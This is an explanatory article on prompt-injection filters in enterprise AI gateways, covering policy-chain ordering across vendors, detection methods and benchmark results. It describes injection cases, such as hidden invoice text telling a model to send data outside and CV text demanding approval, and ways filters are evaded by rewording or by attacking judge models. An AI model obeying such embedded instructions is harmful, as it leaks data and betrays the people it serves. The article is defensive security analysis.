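# Prompt-injection filters in enterprise AI gateways: how they work, what they miss and where they belong in the policy chain

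## What is an AI gateway, and what is it meant to stop?

An AI gateway is a proxy server between an organisation's applications and the language models they use. It applies a set of shared rules to the applications' requests and forwards them to a model, which another company often runs. Each rule, called a policy, is a configured step that inspects, changes or rejects a request or a response. Many gateways include an injection filter, a policy that examines incoming text for hostile instructions and rejects or flags the request when it detects some. The filter is meant to catch prompt injection, in which text that reaches a language model makes the model behave in ways the application's developer did not intend.

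### What a request to a model contains

An application usually sends a model a list of messages, each with a role that shows where it came from. The system message holds the developer's standing instructions, such as what the assistant is for and what it must refuse. The user message holds the person's question. Assistant messages hold the model's earlier replies. The model retains nothing between calls, so the application usually resends these replies and the user's earlier questions with every new question. Tool messages hold tool results, which are text returned by a search, a database, a file reader or another program that the model called. Many applications also add retrieved passages, which are excerpts from documents that a search step selected as relevant. These often have no role of their own, and developers paste them into one of the other messages.

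When the assistant can use tools, this happens in a loop. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes the cycle. The model receives the prompts and perhaps some retrieved text, then generates a tool call. A program executes the call, and the result is added to the context before the model picks its next step. One question from an employee can therefore set off a series of requests, each carrying more outside text than the one before.

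The roles label the parts of a request but don't strictly separate them. Before the model processes anything, software converts the list of messages into what *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for developers, calls "just a sequence of tokens" (words and fragments of words), with special marker tokens to show where each message begins. Developers intend the model to give a system message more authority than a user message, and to treat a tool result as information, not as instructions. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge the source of a text largely by how it sounds, whatever its label.

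In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and a poorly written website passes them to its database, which executes them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. Inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", which it predicts from all the text so far, and no part of that text is guaranteed to be treated only as data. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritise instructions in a designated part of the prompt, or by marking untrusted text. In David C's view, these measures impose a distinction that the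 underlying technology does not make, and there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In 2023, the trade publication SC Media reports, the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) tied it closely to jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into breaking its safety rules. By 2025 OWASP distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect attacks.

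In a direct injection, the person who sends the request types the hostile instruction. Suppose a company provides an assistant restricted to booking business travel, and an employee tells it to forget about travel and write a limerick for a colleague's birthday. If the assistant complies, the injection has worked, because the developer's restriction has failed even though nobody is worse off.

In an indirect injection, the hostile instruction is in a document, web page, email or other data that the application later puts before the model. David C gives the example of a recruiting system that uses a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text to their CV with an instruction to approve it for interview. The candidate has no access to the recruiting system, and the recruiter who runs it has done nothing unusual.

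Direct and indirect injections differ in which input the application has to distrust. Wang and colleagues report that researchers generally treat the system and user prompts as trusted and tool results as untrusted. They label retrieved text partially trusted, since most studies assume that the document store is clean and a few assume that an attacker can write to it. A direct injection breaks the assumption that the user prompt can be trusted, because the user is the attacker. In an indirect injection, the user is honest and the attack is in material that the user asked the model to look at.

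### How seriously practitioners take it

OWASP publishes a Top 10 of security risks for applications that use language models. The current edition came out in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026; Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Prompt injection ranks first for the third edition in a row. Disclosure of sensitive information is second, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency, where an assistant has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, is third.

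Earlier editions of the Top 10 relied only on practitioners' votes. OWASP said in its announcement of 2 September that, for this edition, the project tested practitioners' judgement against thousands of real incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10 project, told the security company ReversingLabs that the project had gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to sort by type.

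Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on those records alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight it hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" and the count understates the danger. That may be right, but the incident records cannot confirm it, because they would also show few incidents if practitioners overrated the threat. Some cases may also be classified as something else. The list has separate headings for the harm that follows an injection, so a leak that began with one could easily enter a database as a leak. The first-place ranking is best read as the considered judgement of people who build and defend these systems, with little public incident data to support it.

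### What a gateway does

Ordinary API gateways route requests by web address and header, and check who is calling. An AI gateway has to do more with the content of requests and responses. *What Is an AI Gateway?*, a page by Palo Alto Networks, which has a commercial interest in the subject, describes the usual steps: the gateway receives a request, inspects it for personal data and injection attempts, selects a model, translates the request into the model provider's format, checks the response, and records the exchange.

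For a working example there is a detailed account from PayPal. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, describe a gateway that in September 2026 served more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses, with over 100 models behind it and roughly 200 billion tokens a day passing through. Its main jobs are typical ones:

- Authentication. Applications and developers present an internal credential, and the gateway supplies the vendor's key, which the caller never sees.
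- Quotas. The gateway checks each request against rate limits and budgets.
- Redaction. Where the use case requires it, the gateway detects personal and payment data and either blocks the request or replaces the data with placeholders. In reversible redaction it keeps the original values and restores them in the response.
- Routing. The gateway decides which provider and which region will answer. The name of the model sits in the body of the request, so the gateway has to hold and open the body before it can send it anywhere.
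- Logging. Each request should leave one usage record, with a price and the name of the responsible user or application.

Two more functions, injection filtering and caching, are common elsewhere. With caching, the gateway answers a repeated question with a stored answer, which saves the cost of generating a new one. A semantic cache also does this for questions that are only similar in meaning to earlier ones.

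### An invoice with two problems

A supplier sends a company an invoice as a PDF. An employee in accounts gives it to an AI assistant and asks for a summary. The application extracts the PDF's text and assembles a request containing a system message with the developer's instructions, a user message with the employee's question, and the invoice text, which the developer may have placed below the question or in a tool message. The invoice contains a customer's email address. It also contains an instruction for the model to send data to an outside address. This instruction is invisible on the page but present in the extracted text.

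This request passes most of the gateway's checks. The application's credential is valid, the department is within its budget, and the employee is allowed to make the request. Identity checks cannot stop the attack because the attacker who wrote the hidden instruction has no account with the company and never contacts the gateway. Only a policy that examines the text itself might detect the attack. The redaction policy also needs to remove the customer's address from the same text, since the address should not leave the company.

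The harm depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that can only return a summary to the employee may produce a spoiled summary and do little else, but one that can send email or open web addresses will leak company data if the model follows the hidden instruction. The request therefore involves the three risks at the top of OWASP's list. Injection is the cause, disclosure is the harm, and excessive agency makes the harm possible.

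### Why organisations filter there, and what the gateway lacks

The reasons to filter at the gateway are mostly the reasons to have a gateway at all. Sasidharan and colleagues observe that when every application connects to every vendor separately, each one authenticates, logs and protects data differently. Injection filters would vary in the same way, with some teams installing strict ones, some lax ones and some none. At the gateway, one rule covers every application, whichever model it calls, and the security team can change that rule without waiting for anyone to release new software. This matters a lot in a large company. PayPal already had hundreds of applications in production and ruled out any plan that required every team to update its own integration. The extra hop need not add much delay either. In a benchmark with a simulated model behind it, PayPal's gateway added a median of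 4 milliseconds on its core request path, though an injection filter that runs its own model would add to that.

A gateway can also log which policies fired, and for which user or team. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack over several attempts. Those attempts may look like isolated oddities across five applications' logs but form a pattern in a single log.

However, the gateway has less information than the application about what each piece of text is for. David C writes that prompt injection arises where developers join their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt. This happens in the application, before the gateway receives anything. When the accounts assistant assembled its request, the application held the employee's question and the text of the PDF separately, so it had their provenance, the record of where each piece of text came from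 and how far to trust it. If the developer pasted the two together, the gateway receives one user message with nothing to mark where the question ends and the supplier's text begins. A tool message is better because it is labelled, but the label may not show whether the file reader opened a stranger's invoice or the company's own price list.

Gateways come with some information about the format of the requests they handle. WSO2's *How it works*, the documentation of one commercial gateway, describes a template for each model provider that specifies how to extract token counts and the model's name. This information doesn't show who wrote a given paragraph of a message or why it is there.

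Whether an instruction is an attack depends on the application's purpose as much as on the text's origin. An instruction to forward data to an outside address is an attack when it appears in an invoice. In an assistant that helps a security team analyse suspicious emails, the same sentence is routine input, and a filter that rejects it makes the assistant useless. Administrators can partly address this by using different settings for different applications. WSO2 lets them attach policies to the individual proxy that an application calls, so the security team could have a less strict filter than the accounts department, although the organisation would then no longer have one rule for everybody. Separate settings still don't identify where text came from. Each application would have to label its text by source and send the labels with it, so every team would have to change its software, which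 a central filter was supposed to make unnecessary.

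## How does a request pass through a chain of policies?

A gateway runs its policies one after another, in a sequence called the policy chain. Each policy receives the request as the previous one left it, so the text that the injection filter examines may differ from what the application sent or what the model will receive. In several products, the order in which the policies actually run, called the effective order, differs from the order in which an administrator wrote them in the configuration.

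### Four phases, two directions

WSO2's gateway makes a good worked example. In WSO2's *Policy execution order*, every exchange goes through four phases:

- Request headers. Headers are short fields at the start of a web request, and they usually include the caller's credential. Policies in this phase run before the gateway reads the body.
- Request body. The gateway collects the whole body, which contains the messages for the model, and then runs the policies that need it.
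- Response headers. The provider has begun to reply, but the gateway has not yet read the reply itself.
- Response body. The gateway has the model's full reply, and policies can check or change it.

Each policy declares the phases it takes part in. An authentication policy often needs only the headers. In the sample code in WSO2's *Writing a Custom Policy for the Self-Hosted Gateway*, a policy that finds no credential returns a 401 error before the gateway has read any of the prompt. An injection filter has to wait for the request body, which contains the messages.

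A request passes through the policies in the order the administrator listed them. Each policy receives the previous one's output, and the provider receives the output of the last. The response passes through the policies in reverse order, so a policy can undo its own change at the same point in the chain where it made it. For example, if the third of five policies replaces names with placeholders, the fourth and fifth process placeholders in both the request and the response. The third then restores the names in the response, so the first and second process real names in both directions.

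The gateway orders policies by phase first, then by their position in the list. If an administrator lists the injection filter first and authentication second, authentication still runs first because it works on the headers, which the gateway processes before it reads the body. Listing the injection filter first therefore only makes it the first policy to read the body.

Any policy can also end the exchange early by returning its own response, which is how an injection filter blocks a request. The gateway then skips the remaining policies in that phase, sends nothing to the provider and returns the policy's response to the application.

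### One chain for the application, another for the provider

WSO2's *Guardrail execution order* describes two such chains in the company's AI gateway. The proxy chain belongs to the entry point that an application calls. The provider chain belongs to the connection with a particular model provider. It makes the changes that the provider's format requires, logs in to the provider and runs any provider-specific checks. WSO2 recommends the proxy chain for organisation-wide content rules, but an administrator can attach guardrails to either chain.

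The request headers pass through the proxy chain and then the provider chain. The body then passes through both in the same order. So by the time an injection filter in the proxy chain reads the prompt, the header policies in the provider chain have already run. One of them may have attached the company's key for the provider to a request that the filter is about to reject. This does no harm in itself, since the gateway has not yet sent the request to the provider. But if a header policy in the provider chain writes a record or calls another service, it will do so for rejected requests too.

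Responses go through the provider chain first and the proxy chain second. For responses that arrive in pieces, however, the same WSO2 page gives the opposite order, which contradicts its own summary and the rule in *Policy execution order*. This is probably a documentation error. A company whose response checks depend on the order should test it on the version it runs.

### Lists and priority numbers

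With WSO2, an administrator sets the order of policies by listing them. Zuplo, another gateway vendor, also runs policies in listed order and stops once one returns a response. A list is easy to review because, within each phase, policies run in the order they are written.

Kong, API7 and the open-source gateway Apache APISIX use priority numbers instead. Each type of policy has a number, and policies with higher numbers run first, regardless of their order in the configuration file. For example, *Enforce AI Guardrails and Protect PII*, a setup guide for API7's commercial gateway, includes a configuration that lists two policies. The first is a prompt guard, which rejects text that matches forbidden patterns. The second is a rewriting policy, which sends the request to a separate model to mask personal data. The gateway runs the rewriting policy first, so, as API7 warns, the rewriting model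 receives the original request before the prompt guard has checked it. An administrator who read the file from top to bottom would wrongly believe that the guard protected the rewriting model too.

APISIX orders policies by priority only within a phase. In an example from Apache APISIX (2023), a redirect policy with priority 900 runs before a compression policy with priority 995, because the redirect runs in an early request phase and compression runs in the response body phase.

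An administrator can change a policy's priority number on Apache APISIX, but its *Plugin* documentation notes that this can't move the policy to another phase or between the global and local groups. Global policies cover all traffic, and local ones cover, say, a single route. The gateway runs global policies and then local ones in the rewrite phase, and repeats that order in the later access phase. A team's policy on its own route can therefore change a prompt in the rewrite phase before an organisation-wide filter examines it in the access phase. The version 3.15 documentation gives a different order, in which global policies complete both phases before any local policy starts. The filter would then examine the original prompt.

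Other vendors leave administrators less choice. Netskope's *Policy Actions* describes three sections that always run in the same order: access control, data loss prevention (checks for confidential data), then AI guardrails. If no policy matches, the gateway allows the traffic. Agentgateway's *Policy processing order* also fixes the order of filters within each phase, although administrators can move some filters to an earlier phase, before the gateway selects a route.

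### Kong's numbers

Kong publishes the priority of every built-in policy. The five below matter most for injection filtering. "PII" stands for personally identifiable information.

| Priority | Policy | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | AI Lakera Guard | Sends the text to Lakera, an outside guardrail service, for a verdict |
| 776 | AI PII Sanitizer | Redacts personal data |
| 775 | AI Semantic Prompt Guard | Compares the prompt's meaning with allowed and forbidden examples |
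| 771 | AI Prompt Guard | Checks the prompt against allowed and forbidden text patterns |
| 770 | AI Proxy | Prepares the request for the model and forwards it |

Three of these policies can serve as prompt-injection filters. Lakera Guard runs before the sanitizer and the two prompt guards run after it, so a company's choice of filter determines whether it examines the original or the redacted text. Kong also has a policy called Injection Protection (priority 1007), but describes it as a check for SQL and similar injection patterns, the older kind of attack on databases.

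AI Gateway 2.0, a newer Kong product, keeps this order. Its documentation, *AI Policies*, gives the first four policies the same numbers as the table. AI Proxy is no longer listed because the gateway itself forwards the request after the policies have run. Its figure of 770 comes from an older list, Kong's *Plugin Ordering Reference*. The numbers occasionally change. For example, a policy that rewrites responses had priority 769 on the older list and has 768 in version 2.0.

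Whether an administrator can change the order of policies depends on the product. In the general-purpose Kong Gateway, a setting called "ordering" makes one policy run before or after another in the access phase, where Kong handles a request before passing it on. An administrator can also clone a policy up to five times and give each clone its own number. Kong advises testing every such configuration by hand, because the gateway can't detect all dangerous ones. Up to version 3.13, changing the order anywhere in a workspace stopped policies attached to individual callers from running, so an unrelated change could disable an injection filter attached to one application. Kong fixed this in version 3.14.

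In AI Gateway 2.0, users cannot override the priority of a built-in policy, so a company that needs a filter in a different position would have to write a custom policy and choose its priority.

A fixed number doesn't guarantee that a policy will run. In AI Gateway 2.0, when policies of the same type apply to a request at several levels, Kong runs only the most specific one. If the security team sets a strict AI Prompt Guard for all traffic and a project team attaches a lenient one to its own model, requests to that model go through only the lenient guard. APISIX would run both the global and the local policy. Kong also lets administrators attach a condition to a policy, and the gateway skips the policy when the condition isn't met. If the condition depends on a header that the application sets, the application effectively decides whether the filter runs.

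### Guards that run in parallel

A filter that calls an outside service delays every request, and the delays add up when several filters run in sequence. Traefik's gateway offers a policy that runs several checks, called guards, in parallel. If three guards take 80, 120 and 300 milliseconds, a request waits 300 milliseconds instead of the 500 it would wait if they ran in sequence.

According to Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, the gateway sends the request to all the guards and forwards it only if they all pass it. If any guard blocks the request, the application receives a 403 (forbidden) response. If any guard fails, for instance because its service is down, the application receives a 500 (server error) response. In both cases, the gateway cancels the guards that are still running.

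With this arrangement, a single guard's rejection is enough to block a request, and a single guard's failure stops traffic that all the others would have passed. The alternative would be to let requests through unchecked whenever a guard failed, which would benefit an attacker who could make one fail.

Parallel guards all receive the same text, so none of them can work on another's output. When they all allow a request, the gateway forwards the original text. Redaction therefore can't run in parallel, because its changes would never reach the model. A cheap local guard also can't save the cost of running the expensive ones, because by the time it blocks a request, the gateway may already have sent the text to every outside service in the group.

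The HTTP status code for a blocked request varies by product and configuration. API7's prompt guard returns 400, which web services also use for malformed requests. Traefik returns 403 by default, but administrators can set their own code and message. One of Traefik's examples returns 200, the code for success, with a note that the request was flagged. An application that checks only the code would treat this note as the model's answer.

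### Whole bodies and streams

Many applications stream a model's answer, displaying it as the model generates it. Streaming is awkward for any policy that needs the complete text. Holding a body until all of it has arrived is called buffering.

Buffering a request adds little delay, since the application normally sends the whole prompt at once and the model needs all of it before it can answer. WSO2's *Write an AI policy for the AI Gateway* tells developers to buffer the request in any policy that inspects the prompt. Kong's *AI Lakera Guard* describes a gateway that also holds the full request in memory, extracts the text that Lakera can evaluate and sends it for inspection before anything goes to the model.

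Buffering a response is much more noticeable. If a model takes twenty seconds to write an answer, a streamed answer can begin to appear almost immediately, but a buffered one appears all at once after twenty seconds. In WSO2's streaming mode, each piece of the answer passes through the policies and on to the application as it arrives. The gateway uses this mode only if every policy in the chain supports it; otherwise, it buffers the response for the entire chain. Streaming through the other policies wouldn't shorten the user's wait, because a policy that needs the full answer can't pass anything on until the model has finished, which leaves the policies after it with no stream to process.

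A policy can handle requests and responses differently. WSO2's sample AI policy, for example, buffers the request and streams the response. An injection filter that reads only requests should therefore still allow responses to stream, provided that its developer declares the right modes. Streaming is usually lost when a policy checks responses. On Traefik, any response guard makes the gateway buffer the whole response.

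As a compromise, a policy can hold back the beginning of an answer, check it and then stream the rest. WSO2's sample code waits for 512 bytes, roughly a short paragraph, then inspects later pieces as they arrive. Kong's Lakera policy can also check a streamed answer segment by segment. If such a policy finds a problem halfway through, it can cut the answer off, but the user has already received the first half.

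### The invoice goes through the chain

Suppose the accounts assistant sends its request, with the email address and the hidden instruction in the invoice, through a gateway that applies four policies in order: authentication, injection filter, redaction and routing. The gateway then calls the model. On WSO2's gateway, the filter could be Semantic Prompt Guard and the redaction policy could be PII Masking Regex, both listed in WSO2's *Guardrails Overview*.

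The request headers arrive first. The authentication policy finds a valid credential for the accounts application and lets the request continue. The gateway then collects the body and passes it to the injection filter.

If the filter detects the hidden instruction, it rejects the request, and the gateway skips redaction and routing and doesn't call the model. The application receives an error code, perhaps with a short message, and its own error handling determines what the employee sees. The employee may simply try again. By default, Kong's Lakera policy leaves the reason for the block out of its response to the application but records it for administrators.

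In the other version, the filter finds nothing and leaves the text unchanged. The redaction policy replaces the customer's email address with a placeholder. The routing policy reads the requested model's name from the body and selects a provider, and the gateway sends the request. When the answer comes back, the redaction policy replaces any placeholder with the real address. The filter and the authentication policy do not act on the response, and the employee gets the summary.

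The hidden instruction is still in the text that the model received. Redaction targets personal data, so it removed an email address, and routing used only the model's name. Neither step checks for instructions, so the chain handles an invoice containing an attack that the filter missed the same way as a clean one.

### What the filter gains by running first

When the filter is the first policy to read the body, no later request policy processes a rejected prompt, the model provider never receives it, and the company doesn't pay for an answer. API7's combined configuration lacks part of this protection because the rewriting model processes the prompt before the guard can reject it.

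When a filter rejects a request, policies that need only the headers will already have run. On Kong, for example, rate limiting has priority 910 and runs before all the filters in the table, so a rejected request still counts towards the caller's limit. This helps against an attacker who sends one variation after another.

A gateway may still log a request that its filter has rejected. When a Kong policy rejects a request, Kong skips the other policies in the current phase but still runs the later phases, including logging. APISIX also runs log policies after a rejection. Security teams generally want this because they look for repeated attempts among the rejected requests. However, the log can become another copy of the hostile text and any personal data around it. Kong's Lakera policy records the reason for a block automatically, but adds the blocked text only if an administrator turns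 that option on. In a gateway where logging is an ordinary step in the request chain, a log policy placed after the filter would record nothing about a rejected request.

The filter itself may also send the text to an outside service. Kong's Lakera policy passes each prompt to Lakera's hosted service, and Kong notes that all inspected requests are then available on Lakera's platform. If the company uses this policy, Lakera receives the customer's email address even when the policy rejects the invoice before it reaches the model provider.

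## How does the filter decide that a text is an injection?

Injection filters in gateway products classify text in four ways: they match it against written patterns, compare its meaning with listed examples, run a small trained classifier on it, or prompt a language model to classify it. A filter's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Judging how well a filter works requires both rates, because a filter that flagged everything would detect every attack but also flag every harmless text.

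### Regular expressions

A regular expression is a pattern that matches a set of strings, such as all US phone numbers. An administrator can write a deny list of these patterns, an allow list, or both. The gateway searches the message and rejects the request if it finds any pattern from the deny list or none from the allow list.

The documentation for Apache APISIX's *ai-prompt-guard* policy gives the example of an assistant that judges whether a purchase was good value. The allow list has a pattern for dollar amounts, and the deny list has one for phone numbers. A message saying that John paid $12.5 for a coffee passes. A message saying that he "paid a bit" gets a 400 error because it contains no price, and a message with John's phone number gets the same error. Apache APISIX checks the allow list first and Kong checks the deny list first, but when both lists are set, either gateway passes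 a request only if it matches an allowed pattern and no forbidden one. An allow list suits an assistant with one narrow job, but it isn't practical for a general office assistant because nobody can list in advance what every legitimate question will contain.

The search runs inside the gateway, without an outside service. Traefik's *From Regex to GPU* (2026), a vendor's description of its own product, puts the delay below a millisecond for typical requests. The same text always gets the same result, so an administrator can find out exactly why the gateway rejected a message.

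Patterns work best on content with a fixed form. Kong, for example, recommends deny patterns for invisible Unicode characters, which can hide text from a human reader but not from the model. But the recommended ranges include two zero-width characters that appear in ordinary Persian text and many emoji, so these patterns would block harmless messages from a company's Persian-speaking customers.

Attacks in ordinary language have no fixed form, so an attacker can evade a pattern by rewording. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the patterns of prompt-shield, the author's own open-source tool, on 8,276 attacks from three public collections that had not been used to write the patterns. The patterns caught 64%, 55% and 85% of the attacks in the three collections. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly override earlier instructions, but only 35–45% of subtle indirect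 attacks without the usual keywords.

Other pattern sets did much worse. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), a set of 75 patterns caught 14% of attacks, with almost no false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, included a simple pattern set as a lower bound. That set caught 3.5% of the attacks in the main test and flagged no harmless texts, but it flagged 23% of a separate collection of harmless texts about security and AI instructions.

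### Similarity to listed examples

The second method compares meanings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The administrator lists example phrases and the gateway stores a vector for each. When a message arrives, the gateway computes its vector and compares it with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

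cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖, the length of a, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If a listed phrase has the vector (3, 4) and a message has (4, 3), then a · b is 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A message with the vector (4, −3) would score 0.

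The threshold is the similarity at which the gateway counts a message as a match. At 0.9, the first message matches the listed phrase and the second doesn't. On a deny list, a lower threshold catches looser paraphrases but also blocks more harmless messages on the same subject. On an allow list, a lower threshold lets more messages through.

Kong's Semantic Prompt Guard has the same allow and deny rules as the pattern-based guard, but it uses example prompts instead of patterns. It runs each message through an embedding model once, then does a quick comparison of the result with every stored vector.

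Munirathinam points out that the method can't catch an attack whose meaning differs from everything on the list. It is also likely to flag harmless messages that share a subject with an attack. An employee's question about how prompt injection works may have a vector close to that of a listed attack, because both are about overriding a model's instructions. Long messages are also harder to check, because a single vector has to represent the whole message, and one hostile sentence in a four-page invoice may hardly change it.

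None of the detectors that Shire and Kim evaluated uses this method, but Munirathinam tested a similar one, which aligns a message word by word with known attack phrases and allows for synonyms. The test used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that are attacks. On a public collection from the company deepset, the method raised prompt-shield's F1 from 0.033 to 0.378. On NotInject, a collection of 339 harmless texts that contain words typical of attacks, it raised the false-positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8%.

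### Small trained classifiers

A classifier learns to tell attacks from harmless texts using labelled examples. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model gives high scores to the attacks and low scores to the rest. In use, the classifier splits a message into tokens, processes them all in one pass and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It generates no text, so it can be fast and small. Language models that write answers commonly have billions of parameters, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million. PIGuard has 184 million, according to *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026).

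Shire and Kim trained three classifiers on 27,093 texts and tested them on 3,918 others from the same sources. The best, built on the pretrained language model DeBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts. A far simpler model that only weighs words and pairs of words reached 0.966. A classifier could therefore score well on this test just by learning which words attacks tend to contain, but it would flag harmless texts that share those words and miss attacks that don't use them.

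Classifiers also have a length limit. Shire and Kim set the limit for the DeBERTa model to 512 tokens, which is a few hundred words. A gateway has to split a longer text into pieces or leave part of it unchecked.

### A language model as judge

In the fourth method, the gateway puts the incoming text in a prompt that asks a second language model for a verdict, then applies a rule to the reply. Traefik describes doing this with Granite Guardian, an 8-billion-parameter safety model from IBM. A one-word system prompt, such as "jailbreak", selects the check. The model answers yes or no in a fixed format, and the gateway blocks the request if the reply contains "yes".

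A judge's prompt can state what the application is for, which helps the judge decide whether an instruction in the text is an attack. A classifier that receives only the text lacks this information.

However, a judge is also a language model reading hostile text. David C's argument about prompt injection fully applies to it, so an attacker can try to make it answer "no". If the gateway accepts only yes or no and gives the judge no tools, a successful attack on the judge can only produce a wrong verdict, but that is enough to get the injection past it.

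Sometimes a judge gives no usable verdict. In *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a usable verdict on only 1,336 of 2,228 prompts. Under a rule like the one in Traefik's example, the gateway lets a request through if the judge's reply doesn't contain "yes". Requiring an explicit "no" before letting a request through would be safer, but it would block more harmless requests.

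Some developers train compact language models specifically to judge whether a text is an injection. In its developers' tests, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) caught 88% of English injections and missed 4 of 4,417 Russian ones. An 8-billion-parameter competitor caught 90% of the English ones.

### From a score to a block

A pattern returns a match or no match, and a judge returns a word. Similarity filters and classifiers return a number, so an administrator has to decide what the gateway does at each value. The gateway can block the request and return an error, forward it with a flag that the application or a human reviewer can act on, or forward it as normal and only write a log entry. A new filter is best run in log-only mode for a few weeks, because the log will show how often it would have blocked the company's own harmless traffic.

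With a lower threshold, the filter catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Shire and Kim measured this tradeoff for a classifier from the security company Protect AI. At its default threshold of 0.5, the classifier caught 86% of attacks and flagged 22% of the harmless security texts. At 0.002, it caught 91% and flagged 32%.

The score is an unreliable estimate of the probability that a text is an injection. Shire and Kim trained their DeBERTa classifier five times on the same data, from a different random starting point each time, and chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a validation set. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the resulting classifiers performed almost equally well. A score of 0.6 can therefore mean different things in two versions of the same product, so administrators should recheck their thresholds after every update.

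A gateway that blocked only the highest scores and logged the middling ones would still wrongly block many of the harmless security texts in this benchmark. In one of the five runs, 63% of these texts scored 0.1 or lower and 32% scored 0.9 or higher, with very few in between. Blocking only above 0.9 would therefore have prevented very few of these mistakes.

Correctly blocking an injection can also keep the assistant from completing the user's task. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) applied Prompt Guard 2 to the tool results of an AI assistant under attack. The attack success rate fell from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of user tasks the assistant completed also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%.

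### How often detectors are right

The broadest independent comparison is by Waibl and two colleagues, none of whom works for a company that sells such filters. They tested 33 safety filters and general models from 17 developers. For prompt injection, they used two public collections with 2,228 prompts in total, 1,766 of them harmless. The rates below are averages over these two collections. The times are averages over six collections, four of which contain jailbreaks.

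| Detector | Method | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Outside guardrail service | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model as judge | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 s |
| GPT-5.2 | General model as judge | about 66% | about 2% | 1.25 s |
| LLM Guard | Classifier | about 63% | under 1% | 0.02 s |
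| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Classifier | about 58% | under 1% | 0.03 s |

PIGuard has the best balance here between catching injections and letting harmless texts through. Lakera Guard catches slightly more injections but flags about one in seven harmless texts. The general models look weak, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Waibl and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was harmful, not whether it was an injection. An instruction to drop the travel bookings and write a limerick is an injection but isn't harmful. Newer general models weren't better at this task. GPT-5.4 caught about 53% of injections, fewer than GPT-5.2.

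These rates don't carry over to other traffic. The two collections date from 2023 and 2024, so some developers may have trained their detectors on them. Other tests of the same detectors gave much lower figures:

- Prompt Guard 2 (86M) caught 37% of the attacks in the main test by Shire and Kim.
- The 22-million-parameter version caught 44% in a 524-text test in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, where it also flagged 14 harmless texts, about 5% of them.
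- PIGuard, without further training, caught 24% and 47% of two kinds of indirect attack in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*. After training on similar examples it caught about 94% of both.
- LLM Guard caught none of the attacks in a deliberately difficult collection in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), at a threshold that limited false positives to 1%.

The last three of these works also present or train their own detectors, so their authors had some reason to choose tests on which existing products struggle. But the PIGuard result is hard to explain by test selection, because the same model's detection rate recovered once it was trained on examples of the new attacks. A classifier's detection rate depends heavily on how closely the traffic resembles its training data. To get a useful measure of a filter's accuracy, a buyer has to test it on attacks and harmless requests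 typical of their own applications.

Results that developers report for their own filters need the same care. *PromptShield* (2025) presents a detector designed for very low false-positive rates and reports that it beats its competitors at those rates. The paper's criticism of those competitors is more widely useful than its ranking. Meta's first PromptGuard, the predecessor of Prompt Guard 2, caught 22.8% of attacks while wrongly flagging 3% of harmless texts. The authors doubted that any model provider would accept a filter that blocked 3% of legitimate use.

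### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Filters tend to flag harmless texts that mention instructions, system prompts or security, a problem usually called over-blocking or over-defence. Ordinary tests barely detect it because few of their harmless texts mention these topics.

Shire and Kim built a collection of prompts to measure how often filters flag harmless text. They took 872 prompts from public collections of chats and instructions, selected by subject, and wrote another 600, including security lessons, attack analyses and technical documentation. A second annotator, who didn't know the first one's labels, checked a sample of 200 and agreed on whether the text was harmless in all but one case. The DeBERTa classifier with the F1 of 0.988 flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the ones Shire and Kim wrote.

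Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for their three classifiers, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of the public prompts. The best of the three classifiers still flagged about 23% on average.

When Shire and Kim added harmless examples with attack-like wording to the training data, the classifiers almost stopped flagging the prompts that the researchers had written, but they still flagged many of the public ones. The added examples resembled the first group more than the second. Shire and Kim did not test whether examples closer to the public prompts would have fixed the remaining errors. This suggests that a vendor's claim to have fixed over-blocking needs checking against a company's own documents.

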